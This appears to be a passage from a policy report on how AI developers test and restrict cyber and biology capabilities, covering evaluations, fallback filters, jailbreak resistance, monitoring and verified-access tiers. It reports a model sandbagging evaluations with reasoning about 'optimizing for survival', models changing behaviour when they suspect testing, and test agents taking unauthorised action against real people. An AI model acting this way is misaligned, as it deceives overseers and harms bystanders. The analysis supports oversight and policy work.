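| Irregular: vulnerability research | Find flaws and write exploits | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evasion | Get past detection and defences | 52% | 53% |

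GPT-5.3-Codex also matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of the company's canary thresholds. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. On CVE-Bench, the test that OpenAI links to consistency, the two models were only three percentage points apart. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be due to chance.

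The improvement was clearer on the simulated networks. In one scenario, the model had to detect that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how the program functioned and use a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when the testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them. It solved 12 of the 15 scenarios, and one of the three it failed required it to evade security software.

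OpenAI acknowledged that its simulated networks lacked the active defences of a hardened target and the clutter of a real network, so the best attack route was easier to find. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, the model completed none of the scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* called the High classification conservative and found the model strongest on narrow, well-defined tasks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that this was the first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026), although the system card said OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it did.

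The precaution was reasonable, since OpenAI could still offer the model widely while monitoring its use and asking some users to verify their identity. However, as each new generation of models does better on the tests, developers will less often be able to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. The label then gives users and governments little idea of how dangerous a particular model is unless the developer also publishes the evidence behind it.

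### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold to apply, so it relied on what the model had done. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help, and had combined several flaws into more sophisticated attacks.

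The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack in a simulation called Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

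Some security professionals thought the public reaction to Mythos was overblown. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), but said the reaction went beyond what people knew about how its abilities would translate to the field. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests, and that its release had not caused a catastrophe.

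In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding a flaw and building an exploit for it as separate abilities. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both scored close to the maximum on many of the older tests.

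The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Reports of serious flaws across 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, heavily audited software that AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which saves human time.

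A model's ability to exploit flaws matters more than its ability to find them when deciding about misuse, because an attacker can't do much with a flaw they don't know how to use. Epoch AI's findings therefore support the view that Anthropic had reason to be cautious. They don't establish how much harm a general release would have caused, which would also have depended on how quickly defenders could repair their systems.

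### Why scores can mislead

Two testers can get different scores from the same model by giving it different software, more time or a larger budget. In Irregular's tests, the older GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100% on network attacks and 80% on vulnerability research, beating GPT-5.3-Codex on both. But Irregular ran the older model in its own software and the newer one in OpenAI's, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the models. Irregular also had to restart GPT-5.3-Codex repeatedly because it gave up or asked for hints, and a tester who restarted it less often would have recorded a lower score.

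A test also becomes less useful once most models score close to the maximum, because it no longer distinguishes a strong model from a dangerous one. When Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns, the version without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and used simulated people.

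A model may also succeed in a way that the testers didn't intend. One of OpenAI's scenarios required GPT-5.3-Codex to find a weakness in a server's encryption. The model instead got the password from a logging service that the testers had accidentally left exposed. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model found the intended weakness. The first result alone would have been poor evidence of skill with encryption, though it did suggest resourcefulness, which also helps an attacker.

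A harder problem is that a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, tested GPT-5.3-Codex and found that it sometimes underperformed on questions about topics such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI counts refusals as successes, but this does not help with sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake.

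A model can deliberately behave differently in a test only if it recognises the test, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, but it does not mean that the model hid its abilities in 96% of capability tests, because alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

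Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated tests of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, it found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. The objection is fair, because without that estimate nobody knows how far to correct the results.

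### Who checks the developer

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself, as is normal in the industry. The main outside testers in government are AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says both have had access to its systems at various stages of development and bring knowledge of national security that companies lack. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems. The US government also has a classified benchmark for cyber ability.

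Realistic testing has its own risks. AISI gave AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people that their task did not allow. AISI then paused its most dangerous cyber tests. On 1 October 2026, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its testing with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. These limits make the tests safer but may hide some of what an attacker could do with the same model.

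Private evaluators depend on what a company lets them see. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement, using an API and some information from Anthropic. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR had more access for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning.

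In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require redactions.

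Those redactions can be extensive. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and indicate which conclusions relied on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists but can't judge it for themselves, which matters because METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

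OpenAI made similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if the findings come out only after OpenAI releases the model.

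Irene Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Deeper access also creates security risks, and RUSI has proposed a scheme that matches the level of access to the risk it brings. An evaluator who only sends requests through an API cannot leak the model weights, but one who works inside the company's systems might leak them, or an attacker might steal the evaluator's account and do so. A company could use these risks as an excuse to keep evaluators out, but a published scheme would at least show evaluators which precautions they must take to get access.

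## Filtering requests and falling back to a weaker model

Most people notice a restriction when a public model refuses their request, or when they see a message that a weaker model has answered it. Passing a blocked request to a weaker model, known as fallback, has been Anthropic's main way of restricting the public versions of its strongest models since it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### What happens to one request

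Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to write a working exploit for a flaw in their company's server. The programmer's account affects which filters apply. Under its 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic already let some users access models without the usual classifiers. This programmer has no such exemption, so classifiers check both the request and the model's output during the exchange, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

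Writing an exploit is a restricted task, so the classifiers stop Fable from responding. Claude Opus 4.8 handles the request instead, and the programmer sees a notice. Opus may also refuse, since it has its own safeguards. If the classifiers had missed the request, Fable might still have refused, because Anthropic also trains it to turn down dangerous requests.

Anthropic then keeps the exchange for 30 days by default. More powerful classifiers later search for jailbreaks, and staff can examine suspicious cases. Anthropic says it logs every time a person looks at the stored data and does not train models on it. If the review finds misuse, the company can close the account or retrain a classifier.

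Several imperfect layers can work well together. If the classifiers miss 1 in 100 harmful requests and the model agrees to 1 in 10 harmful requests, only 1 in 1,000 gets through, provided the two layers fail independently. They may not, because a well-disguised request may get past both.

### What Fable 5 blocked

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but they were much stricter on some subjects than on others, and the biology filter was the broadest. Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. Anthropic was concerned that well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would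 affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic had not trained them for this skill, which could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic published a list of what it wanted the classifiers to block for cybersecurity. The table gives a few examples from each of the list's four categories. Penetration testing means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to test its defences.

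| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; evading security software | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
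| Benign | Debugging; secure coding; installing patches; analysing malware | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests, a practice it calls a safety margin. A request must look clearly safe to get through, so a harmful one is less likely to slip past. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter will reach material that is probably harmless. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin larger than in any previous launch so that it could release the model's other abilities sooner.

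Security specialists immediately noticed the filter catching harmless requests. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security expert, found that asking for secure code could set off the filter, even though Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use. So although fallbacks occur in under 5% of sessions on average, a security researcher might see one every hour and a novelist might never see one.

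Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* called this caution understandable because, without its safeguards, Fable 5 is as good at hacking as the model Anthropic withheld in April. It predicted fewer false alarms over time but no change in the overall approach.

Fallback reduces the harm of a false alarm, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. But users can only take the fallback into account if they know about it. Anthropic at first hid one of its restrictions, under which Fable still answered certain requests about AI development, but with its effectiveness deliberately limited. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Critics objected that users should either get what they ask for or be told that they won't.

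Anthropic withdrew the hidden limits within days and replaced them with visible fallbacks to Opus 4.8. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The 0.03% figure understates the harm of hidden limits, because any user who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether a hidden limit was the cause.

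### How Anthropic narrowed the filters

The first change after launch increased false alarms. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after a US government order prompted by a reported jailbreak, it had a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in that report. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic improved its biology filter in August. The filter relies on a "constitution", a set of rules that separate restricted content from permitted content. Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's testing. After the change, people could ask Fable to interpret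 lab results or explain symptoms, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

An 85% reduction is large, but a developer can always reduce fallbacks by making a filter less strict, which will probably cause it to miss more harmful requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement gives no miss rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the reduction came from recognizing harmful requests more accurately and how much, if any, came from accepting more risk.

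Fable 5.1 eased some restrictions on cybersecurity work at the start of September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promised that the cyber safeguards would intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of this reduction came from a rule change that allowed the public model to search for software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still went to Opus models.

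Fable 5.2, released in November, kept the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, while businesses using the API have to configure the fallback themselves. Anthropic had a newer Opus model by then, Opus 5.5, but it would have been a poor fallback for cybersecurity requests. Without safeguards, it scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, the test of multi-stage attacks, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, a model that Anthropic had restricted only two months earlier. Fallback reduces risk only if the second model is weaker at the dangerous task. As ordinary models improve, a developer has to keep an old one in service or put stronger filters on the new one.

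The safeguards also make it harder to measure how good a public model is. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, although they are the same model. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that a score without classifiers describes a model the public can't use, while a score with them may soon be out of date because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. The article recommends that testers also report the performance developers can count on in practice.

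### Why an accurate filter mostly stops harmless users

False alarms are hard to eliminate because harmful requests are rare. In an invented example, a public model has 10 million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

| Hypothetical result | Original filter | After an 85% cut in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions stopped | 99 | 99 |
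| Harmful sessions missed | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless sessions blocked | about 100,000 | about 15,000 |
| Harmful share of all blocked sessions | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 150 |

The original filter wrongly blocks about 100,000 sessions (1% of 9,999,900). It correctly classifies 99% of harmful sessions and 99% of harmless ones, but there are 100,000 times as many harmless sessions. Even after the improvement, more than 99% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. For half of the blocked sessions to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 1 in 100,000.

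The table's figures hold only if the improved filter still catches 99 harmful sessions. If it caught only 95, the developer would spare 85,000 harmless sessions but miss four more harmful ones. That trade would be easy to accept if the harm were spam, but if it were a biological weapon, a single additional miss could outweigh all of the inconvenience avoided.

Improving the filter helps only up to a point, because the user's intent can't always be determined from the wording of a request. Someone developing a live vaccine has to grow the same pathogen as someone planning to spread it, and a clever attacker will describe the work as vaccine research.

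This is why developers verify users. Suppose that 12,000 of the remaining 15,000 false alarms affect security professionals and biologists, and that verification moves 10,000 of those sessions to a tier with looser filters. The public filter then wrongly blocks about 5,000 sessions, even though it is no more accurate. Keeping it strict is also easier to justify, because fewer of the people it blocks have a good reason to ask. But verification can also fail. If the person behind one of the 100 harmful sessions passes the checks, the expected number of missed sessions roughly doubles, from one to two.

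### Matching answers to credentials

Anthropic's verification programmes loosen the filters for a whole field, such as security or the life sciences. A more detailed design would sort a model's answers into risk categories and require particular credentials for each. For example, an answer about advanced virology might go only to someone with a verified position at a suitable laboratory, who would get no extra help with writing exploits. By checking both the answer's content and the user's identity, the system could refuse fewer legitimate requests and still withhold restricted answers from unverified users.

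The system would first need to recognise which category an answer belongs to. A separate classifier is usually smaller than the model it checks, and may be unable to interpret everything the stronger model writes. The proposal is to build small gated modules into the model itself, one for each restricted subject. During training, gradient routing controls which parts of the model learn from which material, so that knowledge of virology, for instance, collects in the virology module. If the model uses that module while writing an answer, the system treats the answer as virology and checks the user's credentials before releasing it.

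This remains a high-level proposal, and much of it is untested. Knowledge may not stay inside a module, because a model that understands general biology can work out some virology without the virology module. Somebody would also have to decide how narrow the categories should be and which credentials count. An independent security researcher, for example, may be highly skilled but have no institution to vouch for them. People also share passwords, and attackers steal them, so the person using a credential may not be the one who passed the check.

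### How well the filters resist jailbreaks

Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of restricted tasks rather than just one answer. Classifiers have made jailbreaks much harder. In early 2025 the company reported that a prototype cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreak attempts against an older Claude model from 86% to 4.4%.

The results for Fable 5 in 2026 were stronger in some respects. An outside partner sent it individual harmful requests about cyberattacks, plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. A programme that paid outsiders to find weaknesses produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one during a brief initial period of testing. AISI's progress deserves more weight than the failure of known techniques, because a determined attacker has months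 to work and can invent new techniques.

Anthropic also reported that in over 99% of cases, its July classifier blocked the technique that had led to the government order. That figure covers one known technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks techniques nobody has reported. Neither the company's own tests of Fable 5.1 nor the outside tests it commissioned found a jailbreak of critical severity.

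"Critical" is the top of a five-level scale that Anthropic has proposed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. Anthropic illustrates the first factor with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. Before then, a jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The scale would help companies and governments avoid treating every bypass as an emergency, but only if they can agree on what other models and tools can already do.

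Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every jailbreak, and aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone can use them widely. Detection matters because it can limit how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, someone who can try 69 times has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer notices the early failures and closes the account, the attacker may get only a few attempts. The attacker can open new accounts, so the developer also needs records to connect attempts across accounts.

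### Monitoring customers who want no data kept

Many businesses had agreements for zero data retention, under which the developer analyses prompts and answers and then discards them. Anthropic ended this option for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, when it introduced the 30-day rule on 9 June 2026. The rule changed nothing for people on consumer plans, whose data Anthropic said it already kept.

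Anthropic argued that sophisticated attackers can split their work into many harmless-looking tasks across several sessions and accounts. An automated system that checks each exchange but keeps no record of it will miss the pattern. Stored records also help reveal when somebody has stolen a business's login details, because the account starts being used in unusual ways.

Businesses generally accepted the reasoning behind the rule, but many could not agree to it. Banks, law firms and drug companies hold information that only certain people may see, and some would have had to revise contracts and tell their own customers that another company was storing the data. After this pushback, Anthropic dropped the data retention requirement in September, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had announced its own system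 for monitoring without keeping customers' prompts and answers.

Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a business keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, as *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or stolen login details. They send any alerts to the business, whose own staff investigate. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and charges nothing for it, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage. Customers also take on work that Anthropic might otherwise have done, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security managers that they will now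 have to staff the alert queue.

The arrangement should work well against a dishonest employee or an outsider with a stolen password, because the business wants to catch them too. It offers much less protection if the business itself misuses the model or ignores the alerts. Large regulated banks are unlikely to misuse it, so the level of protection depends heavily on which customers Anthropic considers eligible. An attacker who spreads work across several businesses may also be harder to spot when each business holds its own records.

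Anthropic had promised to start introducing the system in the autumn, but when it released Fable 5.2 in November, it was still letting eligible customers use the model with zero retention until the system was ready. The live classifiers still run for these customers, and Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results even when it discards the conversations, but it lacks the full records it had called necessary for catching the most sophisticated misuse. Anthropic makes the same temporary exception for some verified security teams using Mythos 5.2, so some of the users with the fewest filters are among those it can monitor least.

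## Verifying users for cybersecurity work

OpenAI and Anthropic run trusted-access programmes, which give verified users cyber capabilities that the public does not get. OpenAI opened its programme in February 2026 and used automated identity checks from the start. Anthropic began in April by choosing about 50 organisations to use its strongest model. Security teams in general could not apply for models of that class until October.

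### What an applicant has to prove

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the company's current rules, which have three tiers. Defense Access is for protecting systems, Red Team Access also allows authorised attacks, and Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids. A small penetration-testing company would apply for Red Team Access.

An administrator applies for the whole company. They supply its legal name, address and registration number, prove their own identity with a passport or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. The company must then show that it does cybersecurity work. One public credential may be enough, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A company without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services,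 two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

The company must also attest to security measures including phishing-resistant logins, devices under its own control, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. These make it harder for an outsider to use the account. However, an attestation doesn't prove that the measures are in place, and a careless company may overestimate its security.

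Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has slowed the reviews. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. An approved company can give access to up to 75 people, all from the team it named in its application. At first they may work only on the company's own systems. Testing clients' systems, which is most of what a penetration-testing company does, requires a separate approval for each service.

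Anthropic's default data retention applies throughout the programme. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. A company that exceeds the limit on users loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's programme initially reduced refusals on security tasks for individuals who passed an automated identity check, and gave a limited set of organisations more permissive models. On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, along with higher tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they were defenders.

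The highest tiers gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 OpenAI had trained to refuse security work less often. The model could also analyse compiled programs for flaws or malicious code without needing their source code. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI warned that it might restrict customers whose use it could not see, such as those who had zero data retention or reached the model through another company's platform.

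A week earlier, Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to a much smaller group, about 40 organisations according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted objective criteria that it could increasingly apply automatically. Automated checks let a company admit far more people, including independent researchers who would otherwise be overlooked, but they are also easier for dishonest applicants to study and prepare for. The two companies' models also differed in capability, so the difference in numbers partly reflects a difference in risk.

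OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access in place by May for the company's next model. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group, starting with defenders of critical infrastructure, could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive and did not expect to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. From 1 June, individuals who used the most permissive models had to turn on stronger account security, while organisations could instead attest that their own login systems resisted phishing.

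OpenAI kept a restricted top level when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

### The same request at different levels

OpenAI illustrated the GPT-5.5 levels with a request for a working demonstration of how to exploit a published flaw. A defender might use such a demonstration to check that a fix works. At the default level, the user gets either a warning that the chat has been flagged, with directions to the verification programme, or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a tool to check whether their software is affected. At the verified level, GPT-5.5 writes the demonstration, a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, and instructions.

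The user then asks the model to try the exploit on a live system at a particular address. GPT-5.5 declines, even though OpenAI has verified the user, and offers to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack on the live system and reports that it worked against a test server.

Nothing in the second request proves that the user has permission to attack the system at that address, so OpenAI has to rely on what it learned when it approved the user and on what it can observe afterwards. An identity check can't establish permission, because permission varies from job to job. A tester whose client authorised an attack last week may have no right to attack the server they name today. OpenAI acknowledges that broader access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

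### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with partners that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations were joining, for a total of about 200. The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) added that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had reportedly received access.

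Anthropic chose organisations by how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate a small number of places. However, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new participants, so outsiders could not check how well it applied this criterion.

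Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran an earlier Cyber Verification Program that loosened the filters on its weaker Opus and Sonnet models. The program had a single level, and security professionals could apply for it. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced the three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access.

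The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's verified levels for GPT-5.5. A red team imitates an attacker to test an organisation's defences.

| Level | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What stays off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified individuals and organisations | Most defensive work, including malware analysis and checking that repairs work | Stealing passwords, deploying malware, attacking other people's systems |
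| OpenAI: GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group that passes stronger verification | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming | Uses outside the approved scope |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Most offensive work |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration-testing companies and in-house red teams | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Deploying ransomware, damaging physical systems, testing critical infrastructure |
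| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, up to 25 users each | Testing systems such as power grids; research on the most severe techniques | Activities banned in every tier, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks |

Anthropic lets individuals apply only for Defense Access, while OpenAI's May rules allowed for individual users of its most permissive models. OpenAI's ordinary verified users could get a working exploit for a published flaw, but Anthropic lists exploit development under Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access. None of Anthropic's tiers loosens the biology filters.

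The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its access tiers on CyScenarioBench, the test of multi-stage attacks, using Claude Opus 5.5. Without verification, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 of 50 tasks. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, the same number as with no safeguards.

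Anthropic took these results as evidence that it could safely offer advanced capabilities to more defenders. They are good evidence of that for Defense Access, which withholds most of the help that someone planning a complex attack would want. But the filters for Red Team Access provided no protection on this test, so if the wrong person gets into that tier, Anthropic has to catch them through monitoring.

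### Getting the results without using the model

Many defenders need only a model's findings. Output-only access gives them a product that runs a restricted model on a fixed task and returns the result, so they never prompt the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly.

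Since August 2026, business customers have been able to run Mythos 5 through Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning code. The customer selects code that it owns, and the model searches it for flaws. For each flaw, the customer receives a category, ratings of confidence and severity, and a suggested repair, which a person must approve. To work on the repair interactively, the customer uses whichever models it already has access to. The scan does not let anyone ask Mythos to write an exploit.

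Anthropic allows security companies to build a "constrained product" for defensive work if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It also allows a managed service, in which a security company's own staff use the model and send clients only finished work they have reviewed. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely.

This approach could help a hospital or water company that has no security researchers to put through verification. It withholds exploits, which are usually more dangerous than descriptions of flaws, but a description is still useful to an attacker. A dishonest customer could try to scan open-source code that thousands of other organisations run, then write the exploit alone or with a less restricted model. The product therefore needs a way to check whose code it is scanning, but ownership of public code is hard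 to define.

### How many flaws defenders found and fixed

Anthropic reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and that its own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the verified flaws were rated critical or high severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Todd notes that fewer than half of these partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so the overall repair rate is unknown.

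The public can follow the open-source work more closely. The table combines figures from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard with figures from *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis of the same data.

| Open-source flaws, 2 November 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Judged valid | about 6,000 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
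| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 | |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |

The 94.2% figure covers only the candidates that have been reviewed. The findings counted as valid also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports a much lower fix rate of 0.6%, or 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, counted only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Cornelißen points out that Anthropic's total of 629 also includes cases where maintainers released a repair without replying to the report. VulnCheck's denominator also includes unconfirmed candidates, which are any crashes or suspected flaws the model produces, and nobody can patch a candidate until someone has confirmed and reported it.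 The 12% figure is a fairer measure of how maintainers have responded, though it is still low.

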